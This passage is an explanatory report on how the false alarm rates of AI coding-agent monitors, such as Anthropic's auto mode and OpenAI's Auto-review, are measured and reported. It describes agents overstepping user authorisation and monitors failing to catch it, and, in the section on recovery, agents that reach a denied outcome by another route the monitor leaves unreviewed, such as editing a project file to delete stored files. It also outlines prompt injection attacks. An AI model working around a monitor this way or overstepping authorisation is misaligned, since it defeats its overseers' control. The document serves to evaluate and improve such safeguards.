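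The Rogan-Gladen correction can use the same 200 blocks. The model correctly labelled 58 of the 76 false alarms and 120 of the 124 warranted blocks, so its sensitivity was 76% and its specificity 97%. The corrected share is again about 37%, but with a wider margin of 5.6 points.

The two corrections give different estimates if the false alarm share changes. Suppose it rises to 60% the next month, while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model would then call 47% of blocks false alarms. Adding the old seven points would give 54%, which is too low, but the Rogan-Gladen correction would give 60%. Lee and colleagues show this advantage in simulations. The advantage disappears if the model's accuracy changes, for example because an update to the monitor produces false alarms that are harder to recognise. A new random sample would protect against both kinds of change.

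### Ranking alarms without any labels

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, tried to find false alarms when nobody has labelled any of the alarms. They tested monitors that read a record of an AI agent's session and raise an alarm if it looks unsafe. The sessions came from benchmarks, which supplied the correct labels for checking the results:

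| Monitor | Benchmark | Alarms | False alarm share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 1.5 (2B) | ATBench | 56 | 53.6% |
| Granite Guardian | ATBench | 76 | 57.9% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | TraceSafe | 269 | 45.4% |
| StepGuard | TraceSafe | 109 | 39.4% |
| AgentDoG (4B) | Agent-SafetyBench | 2,427 | 8.8% |
| Granite Guardian | Agent-SafetyBench | 1,627 | 26.1% |

The first four rows come from the main test, in which 239 of 510 alarms (47%) were false. The last two rows come from a larger test on another benchmark. The same AgentDoG monitor had a false alarm share five times as high on one benchmark as on another, probably in large part because the benchmarks contain different proportions of unsafe sessions. None of these figures would be a good estimate for a monitor in real use.

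The method learns from 40 sessions known to be safe and a larger set of unlabelled alarms. This is positive-unlabelled learning, in which all the labelled examples belong to one class (here, safe sessions). A simple version would train a model to tell the safe sessions from the alarms, then treat the alarms most like safe sessions as probably false. The 40 safe sessions all passed the monitor, whereas a false alarm is a safe session that didn't, so the model would tend to learn which sessions the monitor passes and repeat the monitor's mistakes.

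Yan and colleagues reduce this problem by adjusting the safe examples to look more like sessions that raise alarms, and by penalising the model less for giving a high safety score to an alarm that might be false. They then train three such models, combine their rankings into one, and refine the combined ranking using similarities between sessions.

The ranking would save time for a team looking for mistakes to fix. In the main test, a team that reviewed the top 5% of the ranking, or 27 alarms, would find about 23 false ones. It would find about 13 if it chose the same number of alarms at random, 12 if it followed the monitor's own scores, and 18 if it asked a small language model to judge each alarm. In the larger test, 94 of the roughly 200 alarms in the top 5% were false, or 46%, compared with 16% of all alarms.

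A ranking does not tell the team how many of the alarms are false, because the same order could be correct whether 10% or 90% of them were. The team also can't estimate the share from the top of the list, which the method deliberately fills with likely false alarms. In the main test, 84% of the top 27 were false, compared with 47% overall. If a team reviewed only those 27 and found 23 false, the false share of all 510 alarms could be anywhere from 5% to 99%.

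The method estimates how much of the alarm pool the safe examples support. Yan and colleagues state that this number, although it looks like a false alarm share, is not an estimate of how common false alarms are. It ranged from 1% to 2.4% in the four main settings, where the true shares were 39% to 58%. Multiplying it by eight made the ranking only slightly worse, so a good ranking is not evidence that the number is correct.

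Positive-unlabelled learning can estimate what share of unlabelled examples belong to a class if the known examples are a random sample of that class. Suppose 80% of known-safe actions affect only files that the agent created itself, and dangerous actions never do. If 40% of alarms are for such actions, the estimate is that 40% / 80%, or half, of the alarms are false. But the monitor probably passed many of the known-safe actions because they affected only those files, which would make such actions less common among false alarms. If they make up 45% of false alarms, the correct share is 40% / 45%, or 89%.

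To avoid this error, the evaluator needs a random sample of the safe examples that the monitor stopped. Finding them means reviewing a random sample of all the monitor's alarms, and the share of those alarms that turn out to be false is already the estimate the evaluator wanted.

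## What the published error rates of AI agent monitors measure

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures suggesting that the monitors in their coding agents rarely block harmless actions. Anthropic gives a false alarm rate of 0.4% for auto mode, while OpenAI reports that its monitor, Auto-review, approves 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. In an independent test of auto mode, however, the false alarm rate was 19.8%. Comparing these numbers requires knowing which actions each evaluator counted and how they decided which were harmless.

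### How the monitors work

A coding agent proposes one action at a time, such as reading a file or running a command. Fixed rules let most of these actions go ahead, and a separate AI model allows or denies the rest.

According to Anthropic, the fixed rules in auto mode approve actions that only read or search files, actions that the user has specifically allowed, and edits to files inside the project folder. Shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere go to the model, which reviews them in up to two stages. In the first stage, the model answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, the model examines the same material again in the second stage and reasons before deciding.

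The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its actions. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the model to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. As a result, the model lacks some relevant facts. If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, the model can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

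Auto-review is a feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which normally works inside a sandbox. Actions inside the sandbox run without review. When the agent needs to go outside it, for example to contact a website, a second agent reviews the request. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, the reviewer usually sees the results of earlier actions and can run read-only checks, so it has more information than auto mode's model.

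Both monitors return a denial to the agent with the reason, and the agent may then try another way. Codex tells the agent not to seek the same outcome through a workaround, and to find a materially safer approach or ask the user. It interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

An error rate for such a system therefore has at least two possible denominators: all the agent's actions, or only those that reached the model.

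### Auto mode's 0.4%

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before releasing it in March 2026:

| Actions | Number | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases in which the agent overstepped | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

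The second stage cut the blocks in the first set from about 850 to about 40, but it also let more dangerous actions through.

The 17% is about nine misses in 52 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared code.

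To calculate a false alarm rate from the 10,000 actions, Anthropic needed to know which were harmless, but it does not explain in its article how it determined this. Reading them all at one a minute would take a person about four working weeks. Assuming they were all harmless would be much faster, and agents rarely attempt anything dangerous. If Anthropic did this, the 0.4% is a block rate, the share of all actions that the monitor blocked, rightly or wrongly.

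Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, and that auto mode caught 83% of the dangerous ones, or about 8. If 0.4% is the false alarm rate, auto mode also blocked about 40 harmless actions, so about 83% of its blocks were false alarms. If 0.4% is the share of all actions that it blocked, it blocked 40 actions, about 8 of them dangerous and 32 harmless. False alarms would then make up about 79% of its blocks, and the false alarm rate would be about 0.32%.

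The two readings diverge when danger is more common:

| Dangerous actions per 10,000 | False alarm share if 0.4% is the false alarm rate | False alarm share if 0.4% is the block rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 10 | 83% | 79% |
| 40 | 55% | 17% |

Presuming that every action was harmless would count correct blocks as errors and so slightly overstate auto mode's false alarm rate. That is a cautious way to estimate the rate, but it doesn't show how many of the 40 blocks were justified. Someone could have found that out by reading just those 40.

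The denominator matters more. Anthropic says the 10,000 are actual tool calls (single actions by the agent) but does not say whether they include actions that the fixed rules cleared. If they do, and the rules cleared 80% of them, the model reviewed only 2,000 actions and wrongly blocked up to 2% of those.

The people in the sample were also unusual because they all worked for the company that built the monitor. By default, auto mode trusts only the code repository the user is working in, but users can configure it to trust their company's servers and storage too. A customer who regularly sends data to internal servers without marking them as trusted would probably get more false alarms than a team that had configured auto mode carefully.

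### Auto-review's 99.1%

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests to leave the sandbox that users had approved in a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex sessions from March 2026. The reference is the record of users' approvals, which is an override log in the terms used earlier.

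Auto-review denied the other 0.9% of the requests that users had approved, or 9 of every 1,000. All nine denials were false alarms if the users were right, but some were correct if users had approved dangerous requests without noticing. In another part of the evaluation, Auto-review caught 90.3% of invented cases of overstepping. If it did as well on real ones, and 5 of every 1,000 approved requests were dangerous, about half of the nine denials were warranted and the false alarm rate was about 0.45%. If 10 were dangerous, all nine denials could have been warranted.

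Trębacz and colleagues argue for Auto-review partly on the grounds that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, whether from fatigue or lack of expertise. The more often users do this, the less reliable their approvals are as labels. Using approvals as labels also hides errors that the users and the monitor share, because a dangerous request that both approved counts as a success.

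OpenAI also gives an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, including those inside the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review, where Auto-review denied 7. That is about 1% of the reviewed actions but 0.07% of all actions. A company could lower the second figure by enlarging the sandbox, even if the reviewer's judgement stayed the same.

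It is therefore unclear which company's monitor blocks more often. If Anthropic's 10,000 actions include those that fixed rules cleared, its 0.4% should be compared with OpenAI's 0.07%, and Anthropic's auto mode blocks almost six times as often. If they include only actions that the model reviewed, its 0.4% should be compared with OpenAI's 0.9%, and OpenAI's Auto-review blocks about twice as often. Even with the right denominator, the comparison would be rough, because a request to leave a sandbox differs in kind from a typical shell command.

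The published rates for catching dangerous actions have similar problems. Auto-review denied 99.3% of invented prompt injection attacks that tried to run hostile code, steal secrets or upload data. In these attacks, instructions hidden in a file or web page are meant to take control of the agent. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the rate falls to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues explain that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. Some of the labels may well have been wrong, but rechecking only the misses favours the monitor, as with the discrepant resolution described earlier.

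Auto-review scored 96.1% on a third test, MonitoringBench, which counts a session as caught if the monitor would have denied any action in it. A false alarm on a harmless action therefore counts as a catch. A monitor that denied 1% of actions at random would get credit for catching 39% of sessions with 50 reviewed actions.

### When the agent finds another way

According to Trębacz and colleagues, Codex finds an acceptable solution without the user's help after more than half of denials. In the snapshot, the agent recovered from four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Anthropic likewise describes a false alarm in auto mode as requiring a single retry, because the agent usually finds an alternative.

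Recovery rates help measure how much trouble denials cause. With manual approval, all 720 requests in the snapshot would have interrupted the user, compared with three under Auto-review. But an agent's recovery doesn't show that the denial was right. If an agent asks to download a widely used software library and the monitor denies the request, the agent might write the missing function itself. The agent has then recovered from a false alarm, but the user may have worse code.

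A correct denial can also leave the agent stuck. If a user asks the agent to delete an old database and it picks the wrong one, it may have no safer way to proceed and have to ask the user. Recovery depends largely on whether there is another way to reach the goal. If agents recover from 57% of false alarms and 57% of warranted denials, the overall recovery rate will be 57% regardless of what share of denials are false alarms.

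The second route may also do the same harm as the first. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, agents that could not find the usual command for deleting stored files often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect. Auto mode's fixed rules allow such edits without review. An agent that switched to this method after a denial would appear to have found a safe alternative. Trębacz and colleagues say they monitor for attempts to game the reviewer.

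Codex users can override a denial by approving that exact action for one retry, although the reviewer may deny it again if its policy forbids the action. OpenAI tracks these overrides but has not published how often they occur. The overrides would identify some likely false alarms, but probably few of those the agent recovered from, since users have little reason to look at those denials.

### 22 false alarms in 111 harmless actions

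Ji and colleagues used a reference that did not depend on auto mode or a user's approval. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of task and ran them in an isolated environment with simulated tools. Some requests named an exact target, and others were vague, such as a remark that a stale job "could use attention". The requests also varied in how many targets they covered and whether the systems were for testing or live use. The reference for each request was a fixed list of the targets the user had authorised.

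The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 111 affected only authorised targets, and auto mode blocked 22 of them, or 19.8%. Fixed rules had already cleared 42 of the 111 because those actions were file edits. The model therefore wrongly blocked 22 of the 69 harmless actions it reviewed, which is the 31.9% discussed earlier.

| Task | Harmless actions | Blocked | False alarm rate |
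|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling computing jobs | 57 | 6 | 10.5% |
| Deleting stored files | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Deleting code branches | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Restarting services | 40 | 13 | 32.5% |
| Total | 111 | 22 | 19.8% |

Ji and colleagues report a false alarm rate of 29.5% for restarting services. They divided 13 false alarms by all 44 actions, four of which were harmful. Each blocked retry also counted as another false alarm, which inflated the count.

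The false alarm rate rose from 9.2% on test systems and other low-impact targets to 34.8% on live systems and other high-impact ones. Some of these blocks are false alarms only by the researchers' criterion. Their list treats a vague remark about a stale job as permission to cancel it. Anthropic designed auto mode to be stricter, so that a question like "can we fix this?" does not count as an instruction. Its default rules also restrict changes to shared systems and jobs that the agent did not create. An evaluator who applied Anthropic's policy would probably count fewer than 22 false alarms.

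The labels were fairly reliable. An AI model compared each action with the list, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. All six disagreements involved file edits, which auto mode's model doesn't review. Errors of this kind would therefore affect the 19.8% more than the 31.9%, because they would change the number of harmless actions.

Anthropic's 0.4% and this 19.8% can both be correct because actions this ambiguous may be rare in real use. Anthropic may also have counted actions that only read files, which Ji and colleagues left out. If the agent in the stress test had also read files 1,000 times, and auto mode had allowed every read, counting those reads would lower the false alarm rate from 19.8% to 2.0% (22 out of 1,111).

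Neither rate applies to every user. Someone who gives loose instructions about live systems should expect false alarms far more often than 0.4% of the time. However, false alarms did not necessarily stop the agent from finishing its work. The task of restarting services had the most false alarms, but auto mode also helped most on that task. The share of requests the agent completed safely rose from 43.8% without auto mode to 59.4% with it. Across all four tasks, that share rose only from 29.7% to 32.8%, a difference of four requests in 128.

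### Denials in a tenth of one customer's sessions

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports a 10% denial figure from the payroll company Gusto, based on Gusto's own analysis of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. False alarms alone could account for this figure, as the opening section showed, so it does not establish Anthropic's conclusion that auto mode is useful at Gusto without slowing legitimate tasks.

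The figure would be more useful if Gusto also published the length of its sessions. If false alarms are independent and sessions are of similar length, the 10% puts an upper limit on the false alarm rate:

| Harmless reviewed actions per session | Highest false alarm rate compatible with 10% of sessions |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 0.4% |
| 100 | 0.1% |

If each session had 100 reviewed actions, Gusto's result would be good evidence that its false alarm rate was well below 0.4%. If each had ten, a rate of 0.4% would put a false alarm in only 4% of sessions. Most denials could then be correct, but the false alarm rate could also be more than twice Anthropic's figure. Any upper limit inferred this way would be too low if false alarms clustered in a few sessions.

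Vorwerck also quotes two Gusto engineers who were satisfied with the denials. One said that when auto mode stopped him, it gave a reason that made sense. This is some evidence that the denials were warranted, but engineers are most likely to remember the ones that halted their work. They may never have seen a false alarm that the agent worked around.

The published productivity figures also don't measure any slowdown from false alarms. Anthropic reports that, among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes. Vorwerck adds that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Removing permission prompts could produce both gains, and a monitor that allowed every action would remove just as many prompts. Gusto could learn more by labelling a random sample of about 100 denials, enough to estimate the share that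 are false alarms to within ten percentage points.

### Harm in sessions that were already suspicious

Anthropic's other comparison uses sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded them and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions. However, the grader may have made errors. The comparison also has a selection problem, because it covers only flagged sessions and the two groups may have had different chances of being flagged.

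The numbers below are invented, apart from the two percentages:

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 (6.3%) | 120 (2.4%) |

Here auto mode has the lower percentage but almost twice as many harmful sessions. This could happen if, for example, the safety systems tended to flag any session in which auto mode had denied something. Many flagged auto mode sessions would then contain no harm, either because the monitor had stopped it or because the denial was a false alarm. If the safety systems flagged equal shares of both groups, auto mode would have fewer harmful sessions, as Anthropic suggests. The post does not give the number of sessions in each group or the share flagged.

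Users had also chosen their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Those who kept manual approval may have been working on more sensitive systems, where mistakes are more serious. But auto mode sessions may have been longer, with more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode's lower percentage more impressive.

Even a perfect version of this comparison would leave the false alarm rate unknown, because it counts only harmful actions.

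### Newer figures

Anthropic has changed auto mode considerably since it measured the 0.4% false alarm rate. The monitor now checks whether code is going to a public or private repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work, and has the hard denies mentioned in the opening section. The extra information could prevent false alarms, while the stricter rules could cause more. Anthropic's August post gives no new false alarm rate, but reports that auto mode's miss rate on attacks by Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

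The same post describes a test in which another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several agents. None succeeded against three Claude models running auto mode, but 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running Auto-review. These figures measure each agent and its safeguards together. Without auto mode, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so Auto-review reduced successful attacks from about 137 to 42. Auto-review prevented far more attacks in this test than auto mode did, even though GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review let more attacks succeed overall.

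The post notes that OpenAI had just released a new version of Auto-review. OpenAI's documentation still refers readers to the evaluation from April.

The newest outside figures come from *Tether* (2026), a November paper on a rival monitor that enforces written rules on an agent's system calls. It tested an open-source implementation of auto mode on benign cases from two benchmarks:

| Monitor | False alarms in 1,590 benign cases | Rate |
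|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, default rules | 155 | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given the benchmark's policy | 55 | 3.5% |
| Tether | 74 | 4.7% |

Under the default rules, most of auto mode's false alarms were blocked file edits that the task description had explicitly allowed. In Anthropic's product, fixed rules approve edits inside the project folder, so many of these blocks might not occur there. The rate also appears to be counted per agent run rather than per action, which raises it in the same way as counting by session.

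Many of the false alarms resulted from missing information about what the task permitted, since giving auto mode the policy removed nearly two thirds of them. But auto mode missed more attacks with the policy, because the model sometimes allowed requests to internet addresses that were not on the policy's approved list.

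## Reporting the rate, acting on it and tracking it after release

Much of the uncertainty about the figures for auto mode and Auto-review comes from details that Anthropic and OpenAI left out, such as whether the 10,000 actions behind the 0.4% included those that fixed rules had cleared. A reader needs eight facts to interpret a false alarm rate:

| Fact | What to state |
|---|---|
| Population | Whose actions the monitor checked, and which actions the count leaves out |
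| Unit | Single actions, tasks, sessions or people |
| Criterion | The written rule for a warranted intervention |
| Source of the reference | Who or what labelled the cases, and what they could see |
| Sampling | How the evaluator chose the cases, and how many ended up without a label |
| Interval | The margin of error |
| Date | When the actions took place |
| Monitor version | The software release, the underlying model and the policy in force |

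A release number alone does not identify the monitor. OpenAI lets organisations replace part of Auto-review's policy with their own, so two companies on the same release can have monitors that behave differently. Small updates can matter too. In *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144*, the developer sayan-oai proposed a minor Codex update that changed both the model's instructions and Auto-review's metadata.

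The statement "Our monitor is 99.6% accurate, so it rarely interrupts legitimate work" is defective. It could describe the monitor in the opening example, which made the right decision on 99,561 of 100,000 actions. But a monitor that never intervened would have been 99.8% accurate, because only 200 of the actions were harmful. The statement also does not show that 71% of the interventions were false alarms, and it includes none of the eight facts in the table.

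A usable statement, for an invented monitor, might read:

> In September 2026, version 3.2 of the monitor, running model M under the default policy, reviewed 4,120,000 shell commands and web requests by customers' coding agents. This total excludes actions that fixed rules allowed. The monitor blocked 20,600 actions (0.50%). Two engineers from outside the monitor team separately labelled a random sample of 400 blocks, using each transcript up to the block, and a third settled disagreements. All 400 received a label. A block was a false alarm if the user had asked for the action and it broke no rule in the policy. The sample contained 288 false alarms (72%, 95% interval 68% to 76%). The monitor therefore blocked about 0.36% of harmless actions (0.34% to 0.38%).

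### What EU law requires platforms to publish

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires online services to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of the software that removes or restricts users' posts. According to the European Commission, services have had to publish these reports at least once a year since 17 February 2024. Most small companies are exempt. The largest platforms must report every six months and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

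The Digital Services Act does not define accuracy. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) objected that literal accuracy is unsuitable when one kind of post greatly outnumbers the other, and that the Act does not specify the correct labels or the test dataset.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) dealt with the first objection. Since July 2025, its template has required platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system. Precision is one minus the false alarm share, and recall is the share of harmful posts that the system catches. Platforms may also describe several other indicators, including the false alarm rate, but these are optional.

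A reader can still calculate it if the three required figures come from the same random sample of all posts. The share of posts that are harmful is

(1 − accuracy) / [recall × (1 − precision) / precision + 1 − recall].

In the opening example, accuracy is 99.56%, precision is 28.6% and recall is 80%, so the harmful share is 0.2%. With that value, the opening section's formula for the false alarm share gives a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

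However, the template asks for all three figures "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this makes accuracy and recall useless, because a set of removed posts contains no harmful posts that the system missed and no harmless ones that it left alone. Accuracy would therefore equal precision, and recall would always be 100%.

The template doesn't specify a reference either. A platform must explain how it calculated its figures, but it could compare its software's decisions with those of trained reviewers or with the results of appeals, and get a different precision from each. Two platforms' figures are therefore comparable only if their explanations show that they used similar references.

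Article 15 separately requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The template divides complaints by the type of restriction, but not by whether software or a person imposed it, so readers cannot calculate how often a platform reversed decisions made by software. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, says that reports often give moderation decisions, complaints and automatic deletions as separate numbers that readers cannot relate to one another. Even a reversal rate for software alone would be biased, because it would cover only decisions that people appealed.

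Outsiders had long been unable to verify what platforms disclosed, and Zornetta (2026) sees the audits required by Article 37 as one of the Act's most significant answers to this problem. An auditor who labelled a fresh random sample of removals could check a platform's precision without relying on its choice of reference.

### From actions to sessions

Users often want to know how many of their sessions a monitor will disrupt. If the false alarm rate per action is *f* and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a session of *n* harmless actions is

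1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

At 0.4% per action, a session of 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one. The average number of false alarms is simply 200 × 0.4%, or 0.8 per session, and this average holds even if the errors are not independent. The 55% does not:

| How false alarms occur | Average per session | Sessions with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, in sessions of 200 actions | 0.8 | 55% |
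| Independently, with half the sessions at 20 actions and half at 380 | 0.8 | 43% |
| Only in a tenth of sessions, at a rate of 4%, in sessions of 200 actions | 0.8 | 10% |

Clustering like that in the last row is likely, because some users work on live systems all day and an agent may retry a denied action in slightly different words. It concentrates the false alarms in a few sessions. For example, auto mode refers the decision to the user after three denials in a row. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, this would happen in about one session in 80,000 if false alarms were independent, but in about one in 800 if they were clustered as in the last row, even without retries. An operator who has session records should therefore count the affected sessions directly instead of converting the rate per action.

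### Keep, narrow or retire

An intervention is worth keeping if the harm it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes. As before, let *p* be the share of interventions that are warranted, and *a* and *b* the shares of warranted interventions and false alarms that people override. The average net benefit of an intervention is

*p*(1 − *a*)*H* − *c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*L*,

where *H* is the harm averted when someone heeds a warranted intervention, *c* the cost of each interruption, and *L* the loss when someone gives up a harmless action because of a false alarm.

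Suppose a coding agent has two permission prompts. One appears before it changes a live database, where a mistake takes ten hours to repair on average. The other appears before it reformats a file, which takes half a minute to undo. Each prompt takes half a minute to answer. Refusing a harmless database change wastes ten minutes, and refusing a harmless reformat wastes one minute.

| Per 1,000 prompts | Database | Reformatting |
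|---|---|---|
| Warranted prompts | 50 | 600 |
| Warranted prompts that users heed | 20 | 570 |
| False alarms that users heed | 19 | 330 |
| Override rate | 96.1% | 10% |
| Repair work averted | 12,000 minutes | 285 minutes |
| Time spent answering | 500 minutes | 500 minutes |
| Time lost by refusing harmless actions | 190 minutes | 330 minutes |
| Net benefit | +11,310 minutes | −545 minutes |

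Users override the database prompt almost every time, but it saves far more work than it creates. They usually follow the reformatting prompt, and most of those prompts are warranted, but the operator should retire it because the mistakes it prevents are so easy to fix.

The estimate of harm is usually the least reliable number in such a table, so it helps to calculate how wrong it could be without changing the decision. The database prompts take up 690 minutes in total and users heed 20 warranted ones, so the prompts save time overall if each of those 20 averts more than about 35 minutes of repair work. The estimate was ten hours, which could be about 17 times too high without changing the decision. The labels don't have to be very precise either. If only 3% of the prompts were warranted instead of 5%, users would still heed about 12 of them and avert 7,200 minutes of work.

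The table leaves out the time lost to alert fatigue. If the reformatting prompts made users less attentive, so that they refused 15 of the 50 dangerous database changes instead of 20, another 3,000 minutes would be lost. This is much more than the time lost directly to the reformatting prompts.

Narrowing is the better choice when the operator can identify the useless interventions in advance. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 database prompts concern a test copy, and only one of the 20 useful refusals came from that group. Removing those 600 prompts would save 300 minutes of answering and lose the five minutes saved by that refusal. OpenAI similarly recommends adjusting the sandbox and adding precise rules, such as one that allows a particular test command, if too many mundane actions go to Auto-review. It warns against rules that allow every command beginning with "python", because they often remove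 the protection altogether.

### Tracking between reviews

Labelled reviews are too slow to repeat every day, but teams can monitor logs continuously to detect changes. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI tracks how often Codex asks to leave the sandbox, how often Auto-review approves and rejects these requests, how much delay it adds, how often users override it and which commands it frequently flags.

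An operator has to decide how large a change to investigate. If a monitor normally denies 500 of 100,000 reviewed actions a week, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 22 (the square root of 500). A common rule is to investigate any week more than three standard deviations from normal, which here means fewer than 433 denials or more than 567. If denials cluster, ordinary weeks will vary more than chance alone would predict, and the operator should set the limits from the variation in past weeks.

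Suppose the count jumps to 800. The log does not show why, but labelling 100 random denials from before the jump and 100 from after it would help:

| | Denials | False alarms in the sample | Estimated false alarms | Estimated warranted denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 70 of 100 | 350 | 150 |
| After, first possibility | 800 | 82 of 100 | 656 | 144 |
| After, second possibility | 800 | 45 of 100 | 360 | 440 |

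In the first case, nearly all the extra denials are false alarms. The monitor may have become stricter, or agents may be doing harmless work that it wrongly denies. In the second case, agents are attempting more harmful actions and the monitor is stopping them, so loosening it would be a serious mistake.

The total number of denials can also stay flat while the monitor gets worse. If false alarms rose by 100 and warranted denials fell by 100, the total would still be 500, so an operator should regularly label a small sample even when the total is steady. Breaking the log down by type of action also helps. A small company with 2,000 reviewed actions a week would expect about 10 denials and could not tell a rise to 16 from chance. But if all six extra denials were among the week's 20 code uploads, which the monitor normally allows, the problem would be obvious.

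Appeals are harder to use this way. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* examined a spike in Meta's enforcement actions and checked the company's appeal figures for signs of wrongful removals. The number of appeals stayed level, which could mean that the extra removals were correct or that they affected people who seldom appeal. The article therefore also looked at how often appeals succeeded, but reviewing a fresh sample of the removed posts would provide better evidence than either figure.

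### The Codex update of July 2026

OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of the Codex command-line tool on 9 July 2026 (Tech Dev Notes, *Codex CLI 0.144.0*, 2026). *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, a post on a developer's blog, reports that the release included a new prompt for Auto-review to improve its detection of dangerous actions. According to the post, Auto-review then mistook ordinary uploads to private code repositories for data theft, package publishing for supply-chain attacks, and routine password changes for attempts to steal credentials.

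OpenAI restored the previous policy four days later, in version 0.144.2. In the release notes, as quoted in the post, OpenAI described this as "rolling back a prompting regression" and did not describe the actions affected. The notes support the account of the rollback, but the post is the only source for the examples of routine work. The post also lists complaints from Codex users about false alarms, but most are about a separate filter that screens conversations for signs of hacking, so they are not evidence about Auto-review.

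The post gives no false alarm rate for either version. A problem this broad would probably have shown up quickly in the denial rate, which was about 1% of reviewed actions in OpenAI's earlier snapshot. In 10,000 reviews, a doubling from 100 denials to 200 would be far more than chance would explain. An operator with a safe earlier version can reasonably restore it first and label the denials afterwards, although it will then miss any dangerous actions that only the new version would have caught.

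Tests can catch a common failure before release even though, as the post argues, they can't guarantee that a new prompt is better than the old one in every respect. If the new prompt blocked 10% of ordinary uploads, a test with 50 of them would have a 99.5% chance of revealing at least one false alarm.

### When users and agents adapt

Comparing the false alarm rate before and after an update can be misleading, because users and agents respond to the monitor in ways that change the mix of actions it checks. Users may write rules that exempt certain commands, give more explicit instructions or switch prompts off. After a denial, agents may avoid similar actions for the rest of the session.

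Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 harmless actions a week, including 500 code uploads. It blocks 20% of the uploads and 0.2% of everything else, for a total of 119 false alarms and a rate of 1.2%. Annoyed users then write a rule that lets uploads run without review. The monitor now reviews 9,500 harmless actions and blocks 19, so its rate falls to 0.2% although the monitor itself hasn't changed. If the developer then fixes the problem with uploads, the rate stays at 0.2% and the fix seems to have achieved nothing.

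For the same reason, a rollback may not restore the old rate. Codex users who exempted their uploads during those four days in July may have kept the exemption afterwards. The old policy had presumably allowed most of those uploads, so exempting them would leave about as many false alarms among fewer reviewed actions. Auto-review's false alarm rate would then be slightly higher than before the update, even with the same policy.

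One solution is to run both versions of the monitor on the same stored actions and have people label those actions without knowing which version blocked which. Any difference must then come from the monitor. But a stored session can't show what the agent would have done if an allowed action had been denied, so this method is most reliable for single actions.

To measure what users will experience, the operator can run both versions at the same time and randomly assign each user to one. The comparison has to last long enough for people to adapt. The operator should assign users rather than individual sessions, because someone who writes an exemption after a bad session with the new version would carry it into later sessions with the old one.
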